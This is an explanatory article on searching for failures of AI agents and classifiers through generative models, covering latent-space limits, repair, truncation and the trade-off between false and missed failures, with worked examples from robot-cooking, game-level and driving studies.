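# Searching for AI Failures Through a Generative Model: What It Keeps Realistic and What It Misses

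## Why testers search through a generative model, and the two errors it can cause

A failure search is an automatic search for situations in which a trained AI system, such as a robot's planner, a driving program or an image classifier, does badly. The system being tested is called the agent under test. Trials with real people or on real roads cover few situations, and no simulator can run through all the possible ones, so testers let a program choose which to try. Many now restrict that program to the output of a generative model, or generator, which is a neural network trained on examples to produce new ones like them. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a general shift toward generators in the testing of deep learning systems. Testers use generators for realism, the quality that evaluations of generated driving scenarios stress most often, according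 to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

An experiment with a simulated cooking robot shows why testers might restrict a search to what a generative model produces. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) puts the robot and a simulated human into kitchens based on the video game Overcooked. Each kitchen is a grid of 15 by 10 tiles, and each tile holds one of eight things, such as floor, a counter, a pot or the robot, so there are 8¹⁵⁰ possible layouts, or about 2.9 × 10¹³⁵. Nearly all of them are nonsense, because a grid filled at random holds on average about nineteen robots and nineteen human cooks. A generator trained on human-designed kitchens produces layouts in a similar style. Searching among those layouts, with automatic repairs, turned up kitchens in which the two cooks get stuck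 in a narrow corridor.

A search through a generative model can find only what the model can produce. A tester therefore needs to know when this restriction makes the reported failures more realistic, and which real failures it causes the search to miss.

### How a generator turns codes into situations

A generator is a function G that takes a list of numbers z, called the latent code, and returns an output G(z), such as a picture, a room layout or the movements of other cars. A world model is a generator that predicts what follows from an agent's actions, so it can serve as a learned simulator. The latent space is the set of all possible codes; in the kitchen study, each code had 32 numbers. The prior is a probability distribution over these codes, usually a bell curve centred on zero for each number. Passing a code drawn from the prior through G gives a random output, so the generator also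 assigns probabilities to outputs, though not every design lets testers compute them. Testers use the probability of either the code or the output to measure how plausible a situation is. Three generator designs are common.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder maps each training example x to a small cloud of codes z, written q(z|x), and the decoder maps codes back to examples. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the training objective as maximizing E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing x from its code. The second penalizes the encoder when its cloud strays from the prior p(z), so that a code drawn from the prior will decode to something sensible. To generate a new example, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it, without using the encoder. Variational autoencoders are known to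 produce blurry outputs because, where the clouds of two different examples overlap, the decoder minimizes its error by returning the average of the two examples.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two networks, but against each other. The generator turns random codes into samples, the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real, and each improves in response to the other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the two to counterfeiters and police. In theory, training ends when generated samples have the same distribution as the data. In practice, if the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it can map many different codes to the same output, which the paper calls "the Helvetica scenario". A GAN also has no explicit formula for the probability of an output, so a tester can draw samples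 from it but cannot calculate directly how probable a particular kitchen is.

A diffusion model is built on a fixed procedure that adds noise to a training example, step by step, until only noise remains. A network learns to undo these steps, so it can turn pure noise into a clean output. Whether the starting noise counts as a latent code depends on the sampler. The original sampler adds fresh randomness at every step, so the same starting noise leads to very different images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced a sampler without the added randomness, in which the starting noise determines the image, including the high-level features that a tester would want to steer. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) ran this process backwards to recover the codes that reproduce given real images.

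### How the search works

A failure search over a latent space picks a code, generates a situation from it, runs the agent in that situation and scores how badly the agent did. It then picks new codes near those that scored high and repeats the process. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives two reasons not to place objects at random. A pot may end up where the robot cannot reach it. And when many objects are placed at random, the average distance between them hardly varies, so very crowded and very spread-out scenes almost never appear.

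A search for the single worst case may keep returning variants of one failure. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the worst case found for each combination of features that the tester cares about. It stores these cases in a grid called the archive, with one cell for each combination. Nikolaidis imagines a robot that lifts a pot back onto a stove after a person has emptied it. In one home the stove is far from the sink, the person forgets to pour out the boiling water, and the robot, overloaded with its arm fully extended, drops the pot. If the features are how rationally the person behaves and how far the pot is from the stove, this case goes in the cell for low rationality and long distance. It stays there until the search finds a more serious failure with the same features. When the search ends, the archive shows where the agent fails, though an empty cell may mean only that the generator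 could not produce a situation of that kind.

### Training data, reachable set and valid situations

People discussing this method often confuse three sets. The training data are the finite list of examples from which the generator learned. The reachable set contains every situation x for which some code z, permitted by the limits on the search, brings the generator's output G(z) within a stated distance ε of x. The valid situations are those in the domain that the agent is meant to handle in deployment. For classifiers, Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label in that domain. For a kitchen, an explicit rule can define validity by requiring that the cooks be able to reach a pot, onions, dishes and a serving counter.

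The manifold is the thin region of the space of possible inputs that contains the realistic ones. Inputs outside it are called off-manifold. Testers have only the approximation of the manifold that a generator has learned, so a situation outside that approximation may still be possible.

Valid situations can be absent from the training data. Fontaine and colleagues filled some grids at random and had an optimization program make the smallest edits that turned them into workable kitchens. The results obeyed every rule but looked "cluttered and unorganized" beside the human designs. Real kitchens sometimes look like that too. A generator may still be able to produce such a layout, because generators also produce things that are not in their training data.

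The generator can also leave out situations that appear in the data. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one diffusion model on intersection collisions from four scenarios, which differed in how the other car arrived. Collisions in the north scenario were far more frequent, and the model missed failures involving cars from the other branches. The researchers then switched to one model per scenario. Image generators have a similar weakness. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf diffusion models render categories poorly when the training data contain few examples of them.

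Finally, a generative model can produce invalid situations. Before repair, most of the kitchens generated by Fontaine and colleagues' GAN were unsolvable. Some had no pot, and in others counters cut the cooks off from the ingredients. The GAN assigns a type to each tile, which doesn't guarantee a clear path or the right number of pots.

### False failures and missed failures

These mismatches lead to two kinds of error. The first is a false failure, a reported failure that does not count because either the situation is invalid or the expected answer is wrong. For example, a robot has not failed if it serves no soup because the kitchen has no pot. The expected answer can be wrong even when the input is valid. Suppose a tester alters an image of a handwritten 4 until the classifier answers 9. If the alteration has turned the digit into a 9, the classifier is right and the expected answer, 4,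 is wrong. Testers say an alteration preserves the label if the original answer is still correct afterwards. Riccio and Tonella found that test generators for image classifiers do not always preserve labels, even when a validator, an automatic test of validity, accepts the input.

A missed failure is a valid situation in which the agent fails but which the search could not produce. More computing time may turn up failures that the generator can reach and the search has not yet found, but it will not turn up a missed failure if the generator and the search limits stay the same. How much missed failures matter depends on how often they arise in deployment. Off-manifold risk measures this as the probability, in deployment, of failures in situations outside the reachable set.

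*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two measures used in research on generators that roughly correspond to the two errors. Precision measures the fidelity of the samples, and recall measures their coverage of real data. The match is imperfect because recall compares the generator with a dataset, and a generator that covered its whole dataset could still be unable to produce a cluttered kitchen that nobody had designed.

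Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose a tester gets too many invalid situations and responds by allowing only codes close to the centre of the latent space. The generator can now produce only a subset of the situations it could produce before, so the number of invalid situations within reach cannot rise, and the number of valid failures out of reach cannot fall. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, saw this pattern in tests of image classifiers, where pulling codes toward the average generally raised the share of inputs that people judged valid and lowered the inputs' diversity. The argument covers only changes that shrink the reachable set. Better training data or a better generator changes which situations are in the set, and may reduce both errors.

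Choosing a generator by how good its samples look can have the same effect as shrinking the set. For example, a narrow image generator might produce an acceptable image nine times in ten for one request and never for another, while a broad one succeeds four times in ten on both. With one draw per request, the narrow generator has the higher average success rate, 45% against 40%. The chance of at least one success in k draws is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the chance of success on one draw, so with ten draws per request the average is about 50% for the narrow generator and more than 99% for the broad one.

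Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, found this reversal in real systems. They compared five fast image generators with the slower models they were based on, using four benchmarks and 256 images per prompt. Every fast generator did better when each model produced one image, but the slower model overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of images grew. The four exceptions all came from one fast generator, which was trained to follow the slower model's denoising path in fewer steps, so the loss of variety is avoidable. Wang and colleagues did not test agents or measure missed failures, but their results are relevant to failure search, which may draw thousands of samples and depends on the unusual ones. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the same point about driving,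 that a generator that concentrates on one or a few of the most likely kinds of failure cannot capture the wider range.

### Validity, realism and likelihood

Validity, realism and likelihood are different properties, so a tester cannot rely on a generator's probabilities alone to decide which failures to believe.

Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look extremely unrealistic but still be a valid input for an animal classifier, because people can recognize an animal in it. An ordinary photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for the same classifier, which will still label it as some animal. Realism also depends on the standard of comparison. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) treats an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a chosen distribution. A scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a handwritten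 digit but not as a photograph of nature.

The most likely output can be unrealistic, as Theis shows with the example of a program that simulates a coin biased very slightly toward 1. The most probable long sequence is all 1s, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. Realistic sequences mix 0s and 1s, though each of them is less probable than the sequence of all 1s. For continuous quantities, probability density also depends on how the quantity is expressed. Under an exponential distribution, values of x near zero have the highest density, but recording e⁻ˣ instead gives every value the same density.

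The gap is visible in trained generators. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a sampler that searches for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood. Depending on the noise level at which the sampler took over, it returned cartoon-like drawings, blurry pictures or blank images, although the training data contained no cartoons. The blank images show that a high-likelihood image can also be invalid, since nobody could say which animal is in them. Fontaine and colleagues' kitchen generator routinely produced unsolvable layouts, so a latent code that is probable under the prior may still decode to an invalid situation.

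Ordinary sampling practically never returns the images that Karczewski and colleagues found. But if a failure search uses a score that rewards high likelihood as a stand-in for realism, that score pushes the search toward those images.

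## Choosing the generator and its training examples

The kitchen study used latent space illumination, which runs a quality-diversity search over the latent codes of a trained generator. Researchers first used it to design Super Mario Bros. levels. Fontaine and colleagues made it more useful for testing by adding an automatic repair step and, in one experiment, a score that rewards failure.

### The procedure step by step

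Fontaine and colleagues first rebuilt 77 levels from the commercial games Overcooked and Overcooked 2 by hand in a simplified simulator. They mirrored each level horizontally, vertically and both ways, which gave 308 training examples. Training a GAN on these took about two hours.

A program called CMA-ME then searches the GAN's 32-number codes. It draws them in batches of 37 from a bell-shaped distribution, and after each batch it shifts the distribution toward the codes that changed the archive most. It measures the change as Δ = f(new) − f(old), where f is the score to be maximized and "old" is the case already in the same cell. Codes that fill an empty cell rank above codes that improve a filled one. If no code in a batch changes the archive, the program restarts from a random code in the archive.

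The generator turns each code into a kitchen, and an optimization program repairs it. Two simulated cooks then have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. The score depends first on how many soups they deliver and then on how quickly. When chance affected the cooks' behaviour, the researchers ran 50 trials per kitchen and took the median. An average could have misled them, because if one cook did all the work in half the trials and none in the other half, the work would look evenly shared. The measured behaviour determines the kitchen's cell in the archive. Each experiment evaluated 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on a computing cluster.

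CMA-ME moves away from a serious failure too soon, because similar failures in the same cell bring little improvement. Many failures also have identical scores, since every run that times out counts the same. Nikolaidis describes a later version, CMA-MAE, that compares each new score f with a threshold t that rises gradually, by the rule t ← (1 − α)t + αf. With α = 0.5, five successive failures that score 100 in one cell count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. CMA-ME would count the first as 100 and the rest as 0. CMA-MAE therefore stays longer near a serious failure, and when all scores are equal it drifts toward the cells it has visited least.

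### What repair guarantees

Most of the GAN's kitchens are unsolvable as generated, so they need repair. The repair program requires one robot, one human, a closed border and at least one pot, onion dispenser, dish dispenser and serving counter. It also requires a clear path from the human to the robot, to all of these fixtures and to every floor tile. Among the layouts that meet these rules, it picks the one that needs the least editing, where moving an object by one tile counts as 1 and deleting it counts as 20. The rules make the task solvable but don't require the kitchen to resemble the training examples. Any resemblance comes from the generator, and large edits can destroy it.

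*Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method on a simplified version of The Legend of Zelda, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door. Repair raised the share of playable levels from a GAN from 24.3% to 100%. But levels filled at random were also all playable after repair, so playability after repair doesn't show that the generator contributed anything.

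The generator's contribution can be seen in the distance from key to door, which human designers tend to make long so that the player has to explore. The shortest path averaged 12.5 tiles in human-designed levels, 8.6 in repaired GAN levels and 7.8 in repaired random ones. By this measure, the generator closed only about a sixth of the gap between random and human design. When Zhang and colleagues built a simplified repair step into the GAN's training, the average rose to 10.1 tiles. They caution that a level can satisfy every rule and still be too hard to play, and that their measures of style are approximate.

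Repair rules can also cause missed failures. The kitchen study allowed at most two of each fixture to keep the planning programs fast, so it excluded valid kitchens, such as those with three pots. The path rule also excludes kitchens divided by a counter, where the cooks would have to pass each other items they cannot reach. Those kitchens would have tested whether the robot could pass items, and one person who later cooked with it complained that it did not seem to know how.

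### Which experiments looked for failures

Only one of the four main experiments by Fontaine and colleagues looked for failures. The other three rewarded good team performance. Their archives still contain kitchens with poor teamwork, because the search also tries to fill the cells for uneven workloads or long delays. But each of these cells keeps the kitchen where the team did best despite the problem, while a tester would want the one where it did worst.

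In the failure-seeking experiment, the robot had to guess what the simulated human was about to do. To find failures caused by wrong guesses, the researchers simulated each kitchen with the ordinary robot and with one that could see the human's current subtask, then rewarded the difference between their results. Rewarding low performance alone would have favoured kitchens where everything is far apart.

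Two of the kitchens it found show different kinds of problem. In one, the cooks got stuck in a narrow corridor. The simulator makes stuck cooks move at random, and when the human stepped back toward the onions, the robot wrongly inferred that the human wanted an onion and did not make way. This is a real weakness in how the robot infers intentions. In the other, the human picked up an onion just as the robot was filling the only available pot, then waited at the pot and blocked the robot's path. This failure comes mainly from the simulated human, whose programmers had not foreseen the situation. A kitchen generator makes only the layout realistic, so a failure that depends on odd human behaviour may still be a false failure.

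### Comparisons with random sampling and direct search

Fontaine and colleagues compared their guided search, CMA-ME, with drawing latent codes at random from the prior. The archive sorted kitchens by the share of time both cooks were active and the time they spent stuck. In one run of 10,000 evaluations, CMA-ME filled 624 cells, 11% more than the 563 filled by random sampling. Across five runs of each method, CMA-ME's advantage was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). It found more kitchens with narrow corridors leading to dead ends, which random codes seldom produce. The score rewarded good performance, so the cell counts measure the variety of teamwork, not the number of failures. Both methods used the same generator, so the comparison cannot be used to find what the generator leaves out.

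A comparison with direct search over tiles could have revealed that. Direct search used no generator. It took a kitchen from the archive, replaced 20 tiles at random, repaired the result and evaluated it, repeating this for 10,000 iterations. Fontaine and colleagues show two of the resulting kitchens and note that they have empty rooms and lack the partial symmetry common in human designs.

The study compared only how the layouts looked. The program had simulated the cooks in every kitchen, but the study does not report how many cells direct search filled or which behaviours it found that the latent search did not. This run also rewarded good performance, and its cooks followed a joint plan made in advance, which removes most chances to miscoordinate. The direct search was also not very refined. It chose each new tile uniformly from eight types, so on average five of every 20 new tiles were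 extra cooks that the repair program had to remove.

The study therefore supports the claim that the generator makes kitchens look more like the examples. It does not show that a search through the generator still finds the valid failures that direct search would find. Showing that would require running both searches for failures with the same agents, features and number of simulations, then having people judge whether the failures found only by direct search were valid.

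### What the user study tested

Fontaine and colleagues also tested whether the differences between kitchens in simulation would appear with real people. They had 27 people cook with the robot online, each in the same 12 kitchens. According to the simulations, three of the kitchens should produce an even workload, three an uneven one, three smooth teamwork and three poor teamwork.

Most of them did. In the kitchens chosen for uneven workloads, the gap between human and robot was larger for ingredients handled and orders delivered, though not significantly so for plates. In the kitchens chosen for smooth teamwork, both partners were active at once for more of the time. But the time spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. That matters for the corridor failures, which rely on a simulated human who ignores the robot. The study did not measure whether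 people found the kitchens realistic or how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

In a separate check, the researchers simulated the kitchens in the failure-seeking archive again, using the original human model and less predictable versions of it, and measured how well each kitchen's new place in the archive matched its original one. For the difference in orders delivered, the rank correlation was 0.76 with the original model, 0.50 when the human acted at random 10% of the time, and 0.11 when it did so 50% of the time. A kitchen's place in the archive therefore depends partly on how the simulated human behaves.

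### The earlier Super Mario studies

In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (2018), Volz, Schrum and colleagues trained a GAN on a single level of Super Mario Bros, cut into 173 overlapping windows. They then searched the GAN's 32-number codes for levels with chosen properties, such as a certain share of ground tiles or many jumps. The search reliably came close to the requested share of ground except when the target was 20%. Some levels had broken pipes, and others were impossible to complete. Volz and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that they only assumed that more jumps make a level harder.

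Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a GAN on 15 Mario levels and replaced the search for one best level with a quality-diversity search. One of their grids had a cell for each combination of enemy count and number of objects high above the ground. The quality-diversity algorithm CMA-ME filled 21.5% of the cells, and random sampling filled 11.1%.

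The advantage nearly vanished when the grid recorded what the computer player did. Eight yes-or-no features, such as making a long jump or collecting a coin, gave 256 cells, and every method filled fewer than 10% of them. The computer player was built to reach the end as fast as possible and ignored most other things. The 15 training levels filled only 20 cells, and the computer player didn't collect a coin or a mushroom in any of them. A cell can therefore be empty because of the computer player's habits as well as because of the generator or the search.

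The score in this study was the share of the level that the computer player completed, which tested whether the level was playable. A failure search cannot test playability with the same agent whose failures it is looking for, because any level that defeats the agent would count as invalid. Nikolaidis gives two further reasons for enforcing validity by repair instead. The score can then measure something else, such as failure, and the search wastes fewer simulations on broken layouts.

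Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, reduced the number of simulations by training a second network to predict how the agent would behave. In Mario, their method needed about 2,500 simulated evaluations to reach a result that took CMA-ME about 5,800. They also searched mazes directly, without a generator, and scored each maze only on whether it had a solution. The search still found failures because the grid recorded the length of the agent's path, which was set to the maximum when the agent never reached the goal. One agent, trained by trial and error, solved a cluttered maze with several dead ends but got stuck in the top half of a maze with very few walls.

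### Choosing the examples

These studies used few examples. The kitchen study had 77 independent designs, and mirroring them added orientations but no new designs. The 173 Mario windows come from a single design and overlap heavily, since each starts one tile after the last. A tester should therefore report the number of independent designs along with the number of training items. None of these studies varied the number of examples to see how it affected the failures found. There is some evidence that the generated levels lost variety, because Zhang and colleagues' 50 human-designed levels differed from one another more than the repaired GAN levels did.

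The people who design the training examples determine what counts as realistic. Commercial designers created the original Overcooked levels to entertain players, so a generated kitchen that resembles them may be unlike any home where a robot will work. A training set can also reflect the taste of only a few people. Zhang and colleagues thank two people for creating 45 Zelda levels, which apparently made up most of their training set.

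Other recent work produces kitchens without training a generator on a collection of designs:

- *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) takes the walls from five layouts that earlier research had used and scatters the objects at random in reachable places.
- *MEAL* (2025) places walls and objects at random and keeps only the kitchens that pass ten checks, so its kitchens follow rules and no designer's style.
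- *DuoCook* (2026) has AI coding agents build kitchens from reference layouts, which people then refine by hand.

Broader training data is another option, but a larger collection helps only if it includes the kinds of situations that the agent will meet.

The tester must also decide whether to include failures or near-failures in the examples, because records of ordinary driving contain few crashes. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes training a diffusion model on natural driving, so that it first generates safe scenarios, and adding separate objectives to make them dangerous. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) describes a generator that first learns realistic scenes and is then trained again with a reward for producing scenes that turn out dangerous in simulation. The second round makes dangerous scenes easier to generate, but it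 also moves the generator away from the data that made its scenes realistic. A generator trained only on collisions may still miss the rarer kinds, as the intersection model described earlier did.

Whether an example kitchen or game level contains a failure depends on the agent. Running the agent through the training examples before any search takes little compute and shows which cells of the archive the examples already fill.

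### Choosing what the grid measures

Features of the layout are easy to compute but may have little to do with what the agent does. In the Mario study, one level had many high objects, but the computer player finished it without reaching most of them. Features of the agent's behaviour can separate the causes of failure. Nikolaidis describes tests of a robot that must infer which object a person is reaching for. If one feature is the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong object, the archive separates failures that follow a wrong guess from those that occur even though the robot guessed correctly.

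Every added feature multiplies the number of cells. With ten levels per feature, three features give 1,000 cells and six give a million, far more than 10,000 evaluations could fill.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They computed the two features for their grid from each tested model's internal activity at the start of a task. Together, these features capture about half of the variation in that activity. The researchers searched 25 simulator settings directly, including object positions, lighting and camera angle, without a generator. Their search score, unlike the kitchen study's, subtracts the size of any repair, which discourages proposals that need heavy editing.

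Their score is the share of four trials in which the robot fails, but it drops to zero if all four fail. This suits their purpose of collecting successful attempts at hard tasks for further training. A tester who copied the score would lose many of the worst failures. A scene in which the robot fails nine times in ten has about a 66% chance of failing all four trials and so scoring zero. To measure risk, the tester would have to keep such scenes and check separately whether the task was possible in them.

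## Setting how tightly the prior binds the search

A decoder turns any latent code, which is a list of numbers, into an output, even if the code is unlike those it decoded during training. If the agent does worse on codes farther from the centre of the latent space, a failure search keeps moving outward and can leave the region on which the generator was trained. Testers therefore limit the search, and how they limit it affects both how many false failures it reports and how many real ones it misses.

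### Latent length and typical codes

The length of a code is its distance from the centre, √(z₁² + z₂² + …). Suppose a code has 32 numbers, as in the kitchen study, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to 32 on average, and a typical length is about √32, or 5.7. *Diamond in the rough* (2021), a paper on image realism in GANs, gives the variance of the length as about ½ for codes with many numbers. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.7, so lengths vary little around the typical value.

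About 95% of the 32-number codes are shorter than 6.8, and fewer than one in a quadrillion is longer than 12. If a search reaches a code of length 12, the generator will still return a kitchen, but the tester has no reason to expect it to be realistic, because the generator almost certainly never decoded a code that long in training.

The most likely code is at the centre, where every number is zero. Probability density falls with length r as e^(−r²/2), so it is about nine million times higher at the centre than at length 5.7. Yet random draws almost never land near the centre, because there is so little space there. In 32 dimensions, the space at distance r grows as r³¹, so the probability of a given length is proportional to r³¹e^(−r²/2), which peaks near 5.6 and is almost zero for short codes. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an upper bound of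 e^(−9d/64) on the chance that a code of d numbers is shorter than half of √d. For 32 numbers, the bound is 1.1% and the actual chance is about one in 200,000. Similarly, the most probable sequence from the biased coin described earlier is one that nobody would expect to see.

A code can have a typical length and still be atypical, as *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out. A code whose first entry is 5.7 and whose other entries are all zero has a typical length, but a standard normal number is that far from zero less than once in 50 million draws.

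### Hard limits and penalties

The simplest control is to reject codes outside a chosen range of lengths. *Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space* (2020) describes a program that changes the apparent age of faces generated by a GAN. The program checks that each new code z of d numbers satisfies ½|d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε, where ‖z‖ is the code's length and ε is the tolerance. This rule excludes codes that are too close to the centre or too far from it. An upper limit of 6.8 alone would exclude 5% of random draws but still allow codes near the centre. If scores improve with distance from the centre, a search will tend to collect cases just inside the upper limit, so a tester should check how many reported failures lie there.

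A penalty instead lowers the score of unlikely codes. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the prior density, which for a standard normal code is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. Moving from length 5.7 to length 12 raises this penalty by 56. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the move lowers the total score by 0.56, so the search will accept it if it raises the failure score by more than that. The same weight can therefore restrict the search tightly under one failure score and loosely under another. This penalty is also smallest at the centre, so a heavy weight pulls the search toward codes that are too short to be typical.

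A penalty of (‖z‖ − √d)² pulls the search toward the typical length instead. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) uses it to search the starting noise of world models that generate video. It adds two terms that penalize noise with the right length but the wrong pattern. One discourages correlations between the numbers, and the other an uneven mix of coarse and fine patterns across the image.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated car whose steering reverses at random 20% of the time. They used 5,000 test cases, each a starting position and a series of steering commands. Because they knew exactly how the car moved, they could work out which cases could take it into a forbidden circle. With the penalties, the search flagged most of the cases that could fail and few of those that could not. Without the penalties, it flagged many safe cases as failures. Drawing ten random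 samples for each case produced few false alarms but missed many possible failures.

In a driving world model with 921,600 noise numbers, removing the penalties lowered the quality of the videos and made them match the requested event less closely. The penalties cannot make a model generate what it never learned. A version of the driving model without collision training did not produce collisions even when the search steered toward them.

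### Staying close to a real case

A tester can also start from a real case and limit how far the search moves from it. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) encode a real image and move its code partway toward the code of an image from another class. They then replace the result with the nearest entries in the generator's learned list of codes, which keeps the search close to codes the decoder was trained on. They count a failure whenever an image classifier's prediction changes.

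Duan and colleagues divided the path between the two images into ten steps and compared moves of one to five steps. The number of failures began to level off after three or four steps, while the distance from the original image kept growing. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this distance was about 0.11 after three steps and 0.29 after five, as measured by a separate vision network. They chose three steps as the default.

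This control limits the size of a change but does not ensure that the original label is still correct. Five steps take an image halfway to another class, where a changed prediction may be correct, and the study did not have people check whether the original labels still applied. The search also stays near its starting cases, so if the collection contains no cluttered kitchens, small moves are unlikely to produce one.

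### Truncation

Truncation pulls every code toward the average. It is common in StyleGAN image generators, which convert the random code z into a second code w before producing the image. Truncation replaces w with w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where w̄ is the average w and ψ is between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.6 each code keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Images usually look more realistic after truncation, so codes unusually close to the average can still decode well, probably because they lie between codes the generator handled in training. Codes very far from the average lie beyond all of those training codes.

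Merabishvili and colleagues measured the effect on tests of image classifiers. In their main search, they blended a generated image's code with that of a rival class and looked for the least blending that changed the classifier's answer. They collected 25 of the resulting images for each truncation setting. Two assessors, who did not know how each image had been made, judged whether it was a valid example of its original class. The table gives the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between pairs of validated images, and a seed is a random starting code.

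| Truncation ψ | MNIST: valid | MNIST: diversity | MNIST: valid per 100 seeds | CIFAR-10: valid | CIFAR-10: diversity | CIFAR-10: valid per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2 | 52% | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 2.3 | 52% | 0.404 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 3.5 | 64% | 0.400 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 2.6 | 60% | 0.406 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4 | 68% | 0.383 | 10.8 |
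| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 3.8 | 64% | 0.338 | 13.6 |
| Chosen per seed | 60% | 0.252 | 9.3 | 52% | 0.421 | 5.1 |

On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 raised the share of valid cases from 44% to 80% and lowered diversity from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the same setting raised validity from 52% to 68% and lowered diversity from 0.424 to 0.383.

The samples are small. On MNIST, the number of valid images rose from 11 to 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in fifty comparisons, and 0.6 was the best of several settings tried. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. On a third dataset, of clothing images, 92% of cases were already valid without truncation, so there was little room to improve.

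Merabishvili and colleagues define the fault detection rate as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong, but the figures they report equal the number of validated cases divided by the number of seeds tried. These figures therefore measure how efficiently the search produces valid failures, not how often the classifier fails on valid images.

On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 doubled the number of valid failures per seed, so a tighter limit does not simply give fewer but more believable failures. One reason is that truncation changes the images, which can create failures as well as remove them. In one example, the assessors rejected the original image, which the classifier had labelled as intended. Truncation at ψ = 0.55 turned it into a recognizable digit, which the classifier mislabelled.

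Validity and diversity also sometimes rose or fell together. On MNIST, both were higher at ψ = 0.8 than without truncation. Both also rose when the program lowered ψ separately for each seed until that seed gave a usable image. Tightening ψ from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced both. With 25 images per setting, some of these differences are probably noise.

Shrinking the reachable set still cannot add valid failures to it, since these figures show only how many failures one search found, not how many were reachable. Moderate truncation can help a tester find more valid failures on a fixed budget, but the higher yield is not evidence that fewer failures are out of reach.

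### STRIVE: a different limit for each car

A tester can also bind some parts of a situation more tightly than others. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) does this with STRIVE, a failure search for driving planners. STRIVE takes an eight-second recording of real traffic, keeps the first two seconds, and changes how the other cars move in the remaining six so that one of them collides with the planner's car.

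The generator is a variational autoencoder trained on real traffic. It gives each car a code of 32 numbers, with a prior that depends on the map and on how the cars have moved so far. The decoder turns the codes into accelerations, and a standard formula for how vehicles steer turns those into paths. The search adjusts the codes to minimize L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll:

- L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖² rewards collisions. Here yᵢₜ is the position of car i at time t, and ŷₜ is the traffic model's estimate of where the planner's car will be. The weights δᵢₜ add up to 1 and are largest for the cars and moments closest to a collision.
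- L_prior = −(1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ log p(zᵢ) penalizes unlikely codes, where N is the number of other cars and p(zᵢ) is the prior density of car i's code.
- L_init = (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ‖zᵢ − zᵢ⁰‖² penalizes moving away from zᵢ⁰, the code that reproduces the car's recorded path.
- L_coll penalizes the other cars for hitting one another or leaving the drivable area.

The weight γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ weakens the prior penalty on the likely adversary, the car closest to hitting the planner's car. A car with 0.9 of the total δ weight has a γ of 0.1, while a car with 0.02 has a γ of 0.98. In the program, the weight on the prior ranges from 1 for a car that is not involved to 0.005 for a car that is certain to be the adversary, a factor of 200. Rempe and colleagues explain that a strong prior penalty made it difficult to get a car to collide with the planner, because their training data contained no collisions.

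The prior therefore keeps the surrounding traffic realistic but barely constrains the car that causes the collision. The steering formula still keeps that car's motion physically possible, but the car may make a manoeuvre that hardly any driver would. A tester who uses this method should check that car's behaviour separately.

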